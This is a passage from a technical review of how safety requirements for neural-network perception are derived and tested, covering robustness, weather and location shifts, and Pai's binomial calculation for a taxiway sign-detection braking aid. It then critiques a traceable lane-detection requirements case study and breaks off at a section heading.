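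Much of this research concerns people who deliberately alter inputs to fool a network. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends proofs that small input changes won't alter a network's answer as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and notes that the methods have progressed from toy problems to large-scale image classification. This is reasonable as a minimum, but it's a poor safety requirement on its own because it doesn't require the answer to be correct. A network that misses a pedestrian in an image and in every slightly altered version of it would still meet the requirement.

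The value of ε also has no meaning on the road, so a traffic expert can say how far away a car must detect a child, but not whether ε should be 0.01 or 0.02. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) want engineers to be able to calculate how robust a perception network must be from the safety of the whole system. They say this requires a much better understanding of how a network's defects affect system safety.

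The distances that verifiers can handle are also tiny compared with real changes. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images, then tried to prove local robustness at 100 images for each network. The verifier succeeded on an average of 82 images at an ε of 0.006, but only 22 at 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.008 is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The verifier had five minutes per image, so it may simply have run out of time on some of the failures. Still, *TSS* (2020) notes that ordinary changes in contrast or brightness, or a rotation of the whole image, typically move an image much further than the usual bounds allow, even though the correct label stays the same, as it does for a car rotated by 10 degrees.

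A larger ε that covered the change in light at dusk would also cover smaller changes that ought to alter the network's answer. Suppose that dusk darkens a bright wall from 200 to 100 on the 255-step scale, a change of 0.39 of the full range. An ε of 0.39 would cover it. But if a pedestrian in a dark coat has a brightness of 40 and the road behind has a brightness of 60, painting out the pedestrian changes no pixel by more than 0.08. The requirement would then force the network to give the same answer with and without the pedestrian.

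Local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image, but a safety engineer cares about every image the car may meet. Rueß and Burton call a network globally robust if it is locally robust at all possible inputs. A network that gives yes-or-no answers cannot meet this requirement and still be useful. Someone could turn a street with a pedestrian into an empty street through a long series of images, each within ε of the one before. If no step may change the answer, the first and last images must get the same answer. Limiting the requirement to realistic images would help, but *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) observes that a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally doesn't exist, so the engineer still lacks a specification.

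A developer can instead list the changes that must not affect the network's output, such as rain or glare, and test the network under them. Someone then has to decide how much rain the network must tolerate, and one proposal bases that limit on human vision.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

By 2020, researchers had named two of the underlying problems, shortcuts and underspecification. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A rule that relies on the zebra-crossing stripes would be one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described how developers can obtain several networks that have equal test scores but behave differently in use.

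A recent example is Le and Cao's set of ten digit-recognition networks, which differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) and were all about 99.5% accurate. At an ε of 0.007, the share of images on which the verifier could prove robustness had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten, about 500 times that of their accuracy. All ten would have met a requirement on accuracy alone. Picking the most robust network is not a dependable remedy, because on a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, networks that did well on one half of the test images did not reliably do well on the other.

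Shortcuts can also inflate scores on a published benchmark. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for driving models, lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained a second version of each model on data split by area, then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the first version could have trained on another drive past the same spot.

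The second versions of the three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100. A model with no sensors, which could not recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For one camera-and-lidar model, DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed and 0.7 elsewhere, and the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. The original version also mapped road outside the camera images or hidden behind objects almost as accurately as road in plain view. It had evidently memorised the place, which would not help it on a new street.

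### How current models hold up

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. The results below are for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather. The mAP covers cars, buses, trucks and people.

| YOLO11m | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
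|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, all four kinds | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Recall, people | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Precision, people | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In fog, the detector missed more people, but its overall score did not fall because it did better on buses and trucks. At night, its recall on people fell by about a third, while its precision hardly changed. A requirement on precision, or on the overall score in fog, would not have revealed these problems.

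The largest drop in the study, 62.9% for another detector at night, needs careful interpretation because the overall score weights each kind of object equally, and the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. The bad-weather images also came from a different data set, so differences in place and camera may account for part of the loss. The experiment measures performance in conditions that the training data lacked, but few developers would deliberately leave out night and rain when training a product.

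Other recent tests also found that performance falls in poor conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that poor light, such as from fog or a low sun, reduced performance the most, and that the drop was larger for more distant objects. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, found that vision-language models consistently performed worse in real-world bad weather.

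Moving a driving model to a new city can affect it as much as a change of weather. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a model trained only in Boston. Its planned paths led to a collision in 0.01% of cases there, and in 0.10% to 0.51% of cases in three districts of Singapore. Cars in Singapore drive on the left, so the test changed both the place and a traffic rule.

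*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) separated such influences by pairing simulated routes that had the same location and traffic, except that one contained something unfamiliar, such as an animal where there would normally be a pedestrian. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. A rule-based program with full information about the scene fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the altered routes were still drivable. One learned planner received the exact position of every object and still dropped from 85% to 58%, so better perception alone would not have prevented this drop. When a large wall blocked the road, usually printed with a picture of a road, the four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero. One of them had lidar, which measures distances with laser light and so should have detected the wall.

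Tests on recorded images may not identify the most dangerous changes. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco altered the camera images of a real car while a network steered it along a public street at 20 km/h. On recordings, simulated raindrops had disturbed the steering output far more than pixelation, with a mean squared error of 0.80 against 0.10. On the street, the car finished its route with the strongest simulated raindrops but swerved off course with the strongest pixelation. None of the five worst cases on recordings was among the five with the highest failure rates in the car. With real raindrops instead of simulated ones, the same network failed all three runs, although on a longer route.

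### Why the two properties are worse together

When a network is both opaque and fragile, engineers need many more requirements and can't inspect the network to find out which ones. If it were opaque but robust, they could manage without understanding it by testing a reasonable sample of situations and relying on it to treat similar ones alike. If it were fragile but readable, they could look up which cues it used and write requirements against the bad ones.

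Rueß and Burton describe dividing the operating domain by *n* features, such as wet or dry and day or night, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty features give more than a million. If the network were robust to 15 of the 20, engineers could ignore those and set requirements for the 32 combinations of the other five. But because the network is opaque, they can't tell which five matter to it. Poh and colleagues suspected that driving models were memorising places and built a test that confirmed it. A requirement against memorising places would now be easy to write, but it wouldn't reveal other shortcuts the models may have learned.

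The people Heyn and colleagues interviewed had this difficulty when specifying training data. Six of the ten said they lacked requirements on variety or criteria for completeness. One had been told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. The answer depends partly on which of these conditions disrupt the network, and developers may find that out only after training it.

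Many teams respond by adding a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the network's output during operation and intervenes when it looks unreliable. Someone has to specify what counts as unreliable, and five interviewees had trouble defining suitable measures. One knew that confidence was important but asked what could go wrong. A monitor also uses scarce computing power in the car and can reject correct detections, which lowers recall. One interviewee objected that safety had moved from the model to the monitor, when it should come from both.

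A monitor that relies only on the network's own confidence scores cannot catch a pedestrian the network misses, because a missed pedestrian has no box and no score. In the weather tests, Mahin and colleagues measured how closely each detector's confidence matched the share of its detections that were correct. For YOLO11m the average mismatch was about 0.02 on clear days and 0.01 at night, so its confidence in its detections stayed accurate even as it missed almost two-thirds of the people.

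### Is the operating domain to blame?

Some engineers might reply that fragility is fundamentally a problem of a badly described operating domain. A detector trained on clear days fails at night because nobody told its developers to include night. Rueß and Burton support part of this view by separating the difficulties any technique would face, because of the task and its unpredictable surroundings, from those a particular technique introduces. Lambertenghi and colleagues also provide some support through experiments on a car with a second driving system, which grouped lidar points by geometric rules instead of using a neural network. With one kind of noise added, this system still detected 96% of the original objects in recordings, but the car failed at all three noise strengths tested on the road.

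Retraining also helped. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained the steering network further on artificially altered images, then tested it on wet ground, with mud on the windscreen, in glare and with real raindrops. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original had completed one. All the runs were on a single 450-metre street that was also the training route, so they show that retraining fixed these failures there, but not that it made the network robust in general. The altered images did not closely resemble real weather, so their variety seems to have helped more than any accurate description of the domain.

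The objection is largely right about night, rain and left-hand traffic, and a developer who lists such conditions can collect data for them. But it doesn't explain why Le and Cao's digit networks, which had the same training data and test images, differed enormously in provable robustness. Abrecht and colleagues also argue that nobody can describe an operating domain in unlimited detail. A description can include wet roads at dusk, but not every pattern of pixels they may produce, and a fragile network can fail on differences finer than any description. Better coverage of the operating domain reduces the number of surprises, but the developer still cannot infer from a list of conditions that the network will behave consistently within each one.

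## How can a tolerated failure rate be turned into a detection rate?

Hawkins's stop-sign use case requires 95% correct frames but doesn't give the inputs behind that figure. Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, publishes nearly all the inputs to a similar calculation for an emergency braking aid used by aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a neural network detects No Entry signs in the images, and other software warns the crew once it has confirmed a sign. The full system can also apply the brakes, but the calculation covers only the warning. Parts of this work have informed the committee drafting the aviation standard ED-324.

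### From a severity class to a budget for the network

In aviation, the tolerated probability of a failure depends on how bad its effects could be. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give an illustrative scale for an automated landing. An erroneous pitch angle could be catastrophic, so they allow it a probability of 10⁻⁹ per approach. They rate a failure to detect the runway as major and allow it 10⁻⁴. They rate a faulty warning about a No Entry sign as minor, because the pilots are already watching for signs and the warning is an extra layer of protection. US guidance allows minor failures a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

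Safety engineers use a fault tree to divide a tolerated failure rate among the parts of a system. The tree is a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches down to its possible causes. Here the warning could fail because of the cockpit display, the braking controller, random hardware faults, or the network and its supporting software. The system has a single channel, so a failure in any one part makes the whole system fail, and the probabilities allotted to the parts must add up to no more than the tolerated total.

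Pai uses the budget for missed signs from an earlier study of the same system, 4×10⁻⁴ per flight. This is a tenth of the total failure budget for the warning, which is 4×10⁻³ for an average flight of four hours. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the budget per sign is 2×10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this target per taxi operation, which makes sense if the aircraft meets one sign on its way to the runway and one on its way back.

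Fault trees don't usually include neural networks. By convention, they include random hardware failures but not software errors, which engineers control through a rigorous development process. A trained network's errors, like other software errors, are not random. Pai justifies including the network on the grounds that images arrive with certain frequencies, so wrong answers do too, and their long-run frequency can serve as a probability of failure. This is reasonable, but the resulting probability depends on the airports, weather and light as much as on the network.

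### Twelve images and six detections

The network has to detect the sign early enough for the aircraft to stop. Pai doesn't repeat the derivation of the time available, but it can be roughly reconstructed from the published inputs. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers 15.4 metres per second. It travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The network has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm one. The system uses 12 images to do this, so it would need about ten per second.

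The software confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. Confirmation therefore fails when there are seven or more misses. Pai assumes that every image has the same miss probability *p* and that a miss in one image says nothing about the next. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

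C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are misses, and the other two factors give the probability of any one such pattern. (Pai's equations have *n* − 1 as the last exponent, evidently a misprint for *n* − *i*.) For a miss rate of 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7×10⁻⁵. The term for eight misses adds 3×10⁻⁶ and the remaining terms add almost nothing, so the total is 5.0×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. At a miss rate of 0.124, the total is 2.0×10⁻⁴, which reaches the target.

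The highest tolerable miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the designer demands:

| Detections required out of 12 | Misses that prevent confirmation | Highest miss rate that meets 2×10⁻⁴ | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.172 | 0.828 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 | 0.876 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 | 0.917 |

Pai reads slightly looser limits from a graph, 0.177 for five detections and 0.087 for seven. A threshold of five would allow a weaker network, but it would also take fewer false detections to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai chooses six detections and rounds the miss rate down to 0.1, which leaves a margin.

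The inputs to this calculation are a severity class, a taxiing speed, a braking rate, a reaction time and the number of signs per flight. Aviation experts can state or look up all of these without having to define what a No Entry sign looks like in pixels. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) similarly derives a tolerable rate of perception errors for cars on motorways from a target for the whole vehicle. It uses how often the car drives in each speed range and how often a potentially dangerous situation arises in that range.

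### From a miss rate to a test

Recall is one minus the miss rate, so Pai requires a recall of at least 0.9 on the test set. But the test set is a sample of the images the network will process, so the network could pass by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits that risk. For *n* independent samples, the probability that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

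Pai caps this probability at δ = 0.001 and sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. Solving for *n* gives ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) = 7.601/0.000288, and Pai's figure is 26,393 samples. A network that passes this test very probably has a true miss rate below 0.112, which is at least 0.012 under the limit.

The safety target alone doesn't determine the size of the test. Using the whole gap instead of half would reduce it to about 6,600 samples. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution, and suggests a normal approximation as one alternative, which would take about 6,800 samples with the same δ and ε. Pai also chose δ to match the target's order of magnitude, but the target limits the probability of missing one sign, while δ is the probability that the test misleads the developer about the network used in every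 aircraft. The inequality applies only to a network that was fixed before the samples were drawn, so this simple form of the procedure cannot also give a size for the training set, although Pai suggests it could.

Whether the images are independent matters more than any of these choices. Twelve images of one sign, taken within about a second, contain much less information than images of 12 different signs. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses a standard approximation in which *N* samples in groups of *m* are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent samples, where ρ is the correlation within a group. If the correlation were 0.6, an illustrative value not measured on signs, each set of 12 images would be equivalent to fewer than two independent images. The developer would then need about 200,000 images from roughly 16,700 encounters with signs.

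Even a weak correlation between test items can make a measured rate much less precise. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the measured rate is 0.90 from 400 texts, and texts by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The margin of error is ±0.043 with 10 texts per person and ±0.093 with 50. Since nobody knows the correlation for runway signs in advance, counting encounters instead of images would be safest.

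### When the images fail together

Correlation also affects the binomial formula itself, with much worse consequences. The aircraft is 85 metres from the sign in the first of the 12 images and about 66 metres from it in the last. If tall grass hides half the sign in the first image, it probably still does in the last. At the extreme, the network either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, so confirmation by vote doesn't help. With a miss rate of 0.1, the network then fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

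In a less extreme case, some signs are harder to detect than others. Suppose each encounter has its own miss rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.1. The more the rates vary, the higher the correlation between misses in two images of the same sign. The recall is 0.9 in every row below.

| Correlation between images of one sign | Probability of not confirming it | Compared with the target |
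|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | one quarter |
| 0.01 | 0.00018 | just within it |
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 41 times |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | about 360 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

Rounding 0.124 down to 0.1 therefore gave Pai enough margin for a correlation of about 0.01, but far too little for one of 0.1.

A few signs that the network never detects can also push the miss rate above the target. Suppose the network never detects one in every thousand signs, perhaps because of an unusual mounting or faded paint, and behaves exactly as the binomial formula assumes on the rest. It then misses at least one sign in a thousand, five times the target, but its recall falls only from 0.9 to 0.8991. Pai's test has a tolerance of 0.012, so it could not reliably detect this change of 0.0009.

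There is good evidence that real detectors make persistent errors, although none of it concerns runway signs. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby moments as highly correlated. In one of their examples, a detector loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. After those three steps, a tracking program that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5% would lower the probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. If the program allowed for persistent misses, the probability would still be 0.875.

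Some objects are never detected. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) found that, on a benchmark for tracking people, 18% of their paths contained no detections, rising to 55% when only more confident detections counted. Detectors have improved a great deal since then. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) reports a lidar system that missed only 0.48% of about a million vehicle instances, though it worked offline on complete recordings, which a system in a moving vehicle cannot do. Its misses tended to involve vehicles that were visible only briefly, and most were of objects with very few laser points.

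Other errors do fit the voting scheme. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines cases in which a detector finds an object, misses it in the next frame, and finds it again in the frame after that. Such misses would hardly affect a rule that needs only six detections out of 12. Motro and Ghosh also found that allowing for persistent misses barely helped with their strongest detector, raising a combined score for tracking accuracy from 86.4 to 86.6. They suggest that few unexpected misses remained, partly because their program already accounted for objects hidden behind others.

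The amount of correlation therefore depends on what causes the misses. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues make this point in *The missing link* (2021), with a calculation much like Pai's for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more leave too little room to brake, so they calculate the probability of at least 14 misses in up to 55 frames. They consider it appropriate to treat misses as independent for typical cars. For an unusual car, one miss probably means the detector will miss it in every later frame too, so they recommend a separate formula for such cars. A developer who followed this advice for runway signs would need to know how many signs are unusual to the network, which is hard to find out when the network is opaque.

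Their results also show how sharply the binomial formula magnifies small differences. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of frames from crowded scenes. But only 67 frames were from crowded scenes, so the upper confidence limit for those was higher, at 0.110 compared with 0.067 for ordinary frames. Although this limit was less than twice as high, the binomial formula gave a failure probability about 180 times as high, 2.06×10⁻³ compared with 1.15×10⁻⁵. Crowded scenes accounted for almost nine-tenths of the total risk, although they made up less than 5% of the driving.

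Engineers can replace the independence assumption with a model in which misses depend on each other. *PEM* (2023) models whether a car detects an object as a Markov chain, so the probability of a detection depends on whether the car detected the object a moment earlier. It fits a separate chain for each set of conditions, such as how much of the object is hidden. The timing of misses can matter more than their number. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps between detections were short, and the length of the gaps affected its success much more than the overall detection rate did. For the braking aid, this suggests limiting how often the network misses a sign many times in a row, which an average such as recall does not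 measure.

### Pai's reply

Pai acknowledges that the 12 images are correlated and that the binomial model's independence condition "is not met", but argues that independence is assumed only to set the requirements. Developers must verify the finished component with correlated data against all ten requirements in the paper. The first requirement is the safety target itself, a probability of less than 2×10⁻⁴ of missing a sign per taxi operation.

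This makes the requirements sufficient as a set, because a component that actually meets the first one misses few enough signs, whatever the correlation between images. But that guarantee comes entirely from the first requirement. A recall of 0.9 doesn't provide it alone and, strictly, isn't even necessary, since a network that detected each sign in exactly six of the 12 images would have a recall of 0.5 and would never fail to confirm a sign.

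Pai also argues that the requirements meet the target "by construction", because random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. This doesn't follow, because a network that misses one sign in ten completely also lies between those extremes and has the required recall, but fails 500 times as often as the target allows. If misses always came in groups of seven per window, the same miss rate of 0.1 would leave 17% of signs unconfirmed, rather than 10%.

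The same reasoning gives a miss rate that would be safe whatever pattern the misses follow. Each failure needs at least seven misses out of 12, so the miss rate can be at most 7/12 of the target, or about 1.2×10⁻⁴. This limit is about 850 times stricter than 0.1 and corresponds to a recall of 0.9999. The required recall looks so easy to achieve because misses are assumed to be independent.

The figure of 0.9 is still useful for rejecting weak networks early. With a recall of 0.8, the network would fail about 20 times too often even if its errors were independent, so a developer who measured 0.8 could go back to training without running the full test. Approval would have to rest on the top-level requirement, which takes thousands of separate encounters with signs to verify. Durand and colleagues treat the network as a black box and estimate this kind of quantity, its probability of failure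 over the whole operating domain, without deriving a recall first.

Another of Pai's requirements needs clarification before anybody can test it. It limits the "tolerable miss ratio" to 0.187 per window, or 2.2 misses out of 12, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. Even with independent images, a network with a miss rate of 0.1 would have three or more misses in 11% of windows, while the confirmation rule tolerates as many as six. The limit makes sense for an average over many windows, but if it applied to each window, a network that meets the safety target would fail the requirement.

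### An earlier answer for the same system

Pai takes the system and its budgets from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution, required five detections and arrived at a tolerable miss rate of 0.19. That miss rate allows a recall of 0.81, which is lower than the 0.9 Pai requires.

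The Poisson distribution suits rare events with many opportunities to occur, but a window has only 12 images and about one in five is missed. Pai reports that the earlier study acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise. Under the binomial formula, a miss rate of 0.19 with five required detections gives a failure probability of 4.0×10⁻⁴, twice the target for a single sign. Pai doesn't explain how the earlier study applied the Poisson distribution, and the most obvious way doesn't reproduce its result. With an average of 12 × 0.19 = 2.28 misses per window, the probability of eight or more misses would be about 2.5×10⁻³.

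Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. A warning can be missing when all the equipment is working, because the network didn't detect the sign. This correction is important because it treats the network's ordinary errors as a hazard in their own right. The change of distribution matters less, because it affects the failure probability by only a small factor. Correlation between images, which neither distribution allows for, can affect it by a factor of hundreds.

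Both versions depend on a single network. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, describes a related design that runs two networks with different architectures. Different people developed the networks, using images from different flight simulators, and a monitor blocks the output unless both report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. This protects well against false alarms but can increase misses, because both networks have to detect the sign. If each had a recall of 0.9 and their errors were independent, both would detect a sign in only 81% of images, and under Pai's rule of six in 12 they would fail to confirm it at about 14 times the tolerated rate. The monitor marks its output as invalid when the networks disagree, so the crew could still learn that something was wrong.

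The data requirements in *Runway Sign Classifier* also call for images of signs between 10 and 16 metres away. An aircraft using the braking aid at full taxiing speed needs 20 metres just to brake. Recall measured at such short distances would be weak evidence of recall on the 12 images that count for Pai's system, which the camera takes from more than 60 metres away.

### False alarms, robustness and drift

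The fault tree's budget of 2×10⁻⁴ covers every malfunction of sign detection, including false alarms. Pai gives all of it to misses and assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, conceding that this makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be". If the budget were split equally between misses and false alarms, the highest tolerable miss rate would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.111, so the requirement of 0.1 could stay.

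Setting a limit for the false alarms themselves is harder. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, allows false alarms in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. But it adapts its requirements from earlier publications, and no calculation links them to a tolerated number of accidents. Putting 0.1% into Pai's binomial formula would give a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ for six false detections in 12 images, which would make false warnings seem practically impossible.

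This result also depends on errors being independent. Motro and Ghosh show a case in which a detector mistook a group of objects, including a bicycle, a signpost and barrier poles, for a car over several time steps, until the viewing angle changed. The detector's confidence was only about 0.15 each time. In their simplified example, a tracker that treated four such detections as independent evidence would be 99.8% certain that the car was real. Allowing for persistent false alarms raised their tracking score with the strongest detector from 81.4 to 86.6, a much larger gain than from allowing for persistent misses. A billboard that resembles a No Entry sign could likewise trigger a warning every time an aircraft passed it.

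Pai also leaves robustness to future work, but attributes a network's fragility to an inadequate description of the operating domain and proposes including unusual and degraded images in both the domain and the test. The total miss rate of 0.124 would then have to cover both ordinary errors and those caused by disturbances. It is an open question how much of that rate to reserve for disturbances, and some networks would exceed the total. For example, a network for vision-based landing in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) had a recall of 0.781 on one set of test images, which is a miss rate of 0.219. With that recall, the braking aid would miss about 33 times as many signs as tolerated, even if its errors were independent.

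The calculation also assumes that the miss rate stays constant in service. Pai points out that it can change if the mix of images drifts, for example because the airline starts flying to other airports, and that the safety target therefore holds only while the mix is stable. Even a rise in the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.15 would increase the probability of not confirming a sign 13-fold, to more than three times the target. The airline could not discover this rise from the network's detections alone, because they don't include the missed signs.

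## Does a full chain from vehicle hazard to model metric hold together?

Pai derives a recall value from a budget for missed signs. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempt a longer derivation, from the hazard of a car leaving its lane to four limits on a neural network that finds lane markings. Shahbeigi and Hawkins had found that neither SACE nor AMLAS explains in detail how to write such requirements, and the team wanted to fill that gap. They call their paper the first detailed case study of its kind, although four years earlier *The missing link* had traced a tolerated crash rate down to errors in single frames.

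The car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. The network finds the lane markings in camera images, tracking software uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car doesn't overtake. The requirements run from the whole vehicle down to the network:

| Requirement | Value | Basis | Can a reader reproduce it? |
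|---|---|---|---|
| Car leaves its safe area | below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Judgement | No |
| Lateral error | at most 0.66 m | Physics, plus a margin | Partly |
| How long a larger error may last | 143 frames | Probably physics | No |
| How long the tracker may extrapolate | 0.94 s | Physics | Apparently |
| Failure budget for perception | 4.7×10⁻⁹ per hour | Borrowed data | Yes |
| Failures per frame | below 0.027 | Statistics | Only with impossible probabilities |
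| Accuracy of the network | at least 0.889 | Judgement | No |
| Recall and precision | above 0.910 and 0.995 | Statistics | No |
| Mean squared error | below 0.66 m | Copied from the lateral limit | The units don't match |

The case study follows a single hazard. An analysis published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, identified five vehicle-level safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements for a generic lane-centring system, so a real developer would need many chains from hazard to metric.

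### Distances and times

A 1.8-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has (3.7 − 1.8)/2 = 0.95 metres on each side. *LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula in a safety score for lane detectors and keeps a fifth of the distance in reserve, which would leave 0.76 metres here. The limit of 0.66 metres is therefore plausible and slightly stricter. Shahbeigi and colleagues say it comes from a calculation of the safe drivable area, but they don't publish the calculation.

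They don't derive the 0.94 seconds either, but it matches a simple manoeuvre. They give the car a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². If this applies sideways, a car that accelerates sideways for half the time and slows that movement for the other half needs 2√(0.66/3) = 0.94 seconds to shift by 0.66 metres. Elsewhere they equate 0.94 seconds with 94 frames, which implies 100 frames per second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds.

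This second duration is harder to justify. Accelerating sideways at 3 m/s², the car would cross the 0.95 metres to the line in 0.80 seconds. The requirement sets no upper limit on the error during the 143 frames, so it would allow a large error to last long enough for the car to leave its lane. Gamerdinger and colleagues count a deviation once it lasts for the distance the car travels during its processing delay. This car travels 44 metres in 143 frames.

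### A failure budget from other people's test cars

Shahbeigi and colleagues cite Shalev-Shwartz's formal model of safe driving for the risk budgets, but do not show how 10⁻⁸ per hour follows from it. They allocate the budget using disengagement counts from *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023). The counts cover occasions in the reporting year to November 2021 when a test car in California gave up control or its driver took over.

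The allocation appears to be proportional to each part's share of disengagements. Perception accounted for 1,229 of the 2,629 disengagements, and the same fraction of 10⁻⁸ is 4.7×10⁻⁹, the published budget for perception. Lane detection accounted for 157, which gives 6×10⁻¹⁰, the figure that Shahbeigi and colleagues use for the network. Dividing the budget this way is a reasonable starting point, but it requires every part to improve by the same factor. For lane detection that factor is about 800,000, because Richter and colleagues estimate 4.76×10⁻⁴ failures per hour.

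The published hourly rates also correspond to much slower driving, at an average of 20 km/h compared with 112 km/h on a highway. The test drivers initiated all 157 lane-detection disengagements, so the count partly measures how cautious the drivers were. Richter and colleagues only assume that disengagements correlate with failures.

A more serious problem is that Shahbeigi and colleagues use 6×10⁻¹⁰ as the limit for one run of 143 frames, although it is a limit for a whole hour if the reconstruction is right. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs. A network that failed with that probability in each run would have a failure probability of about 1.5×10⁻⁶ per hour, 150 times the target for the whole car.

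### A template for the requirement

Shahbeigi and colleagues first try writing the network's requirements in EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a set of sentence patterns for clear requirements. Their example requires the detector to send lane positions to the tracker whenever the markings are visible to the detector. This states a condition and a response, but gives no way to judge a detector that responds correctly most of the time. FRET, a NASA tool, turns structured English into formal logic that software can check, but its template was designed for deterministic components.

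The York template extends FRET's and has seven main fields:

- The context is the part of the operating domain in which the requirement applies.
- The condition says when it applies, for example while markings are visible.
- The metric is a measurable quantity, such as lateral error.
- The acceptance criterion is the threshold for that metric.
- The input number is the run of images over which the developer judges it.
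- The probability of failure limits how often the network may violate the requirement.
- The confidence expresses how certain the requirement is.

A requirement with numbers from the case study might read: "In sunshine on a motorway, while markings are visible, the lateral error shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability below 6×10⁻¹⁰ per hour." The limit on consecutive frames is the most useful addition because it separates brief errors, which the tracker can bridge, from lasting ones.

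The confidence field is the least clear. Shahbeigi and colleagues define it both as how often the condition must hold, for example always or at least 90% of the time, and as a measure of uncertainty about the requirement. If a requirement has to hold only 90% of the time, a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is pointless, whereas 90% confidence in a test result is an ordinary statistical statement. They leave the field to later work. Their final requirements for the network also don't use the template's most useful parts. The accuracy requirement is only that accuracy shall not be less than 0.889, with no run of images and no failure probability.

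### From 6×10⁻¹⁰ to 0.027 to 0.889

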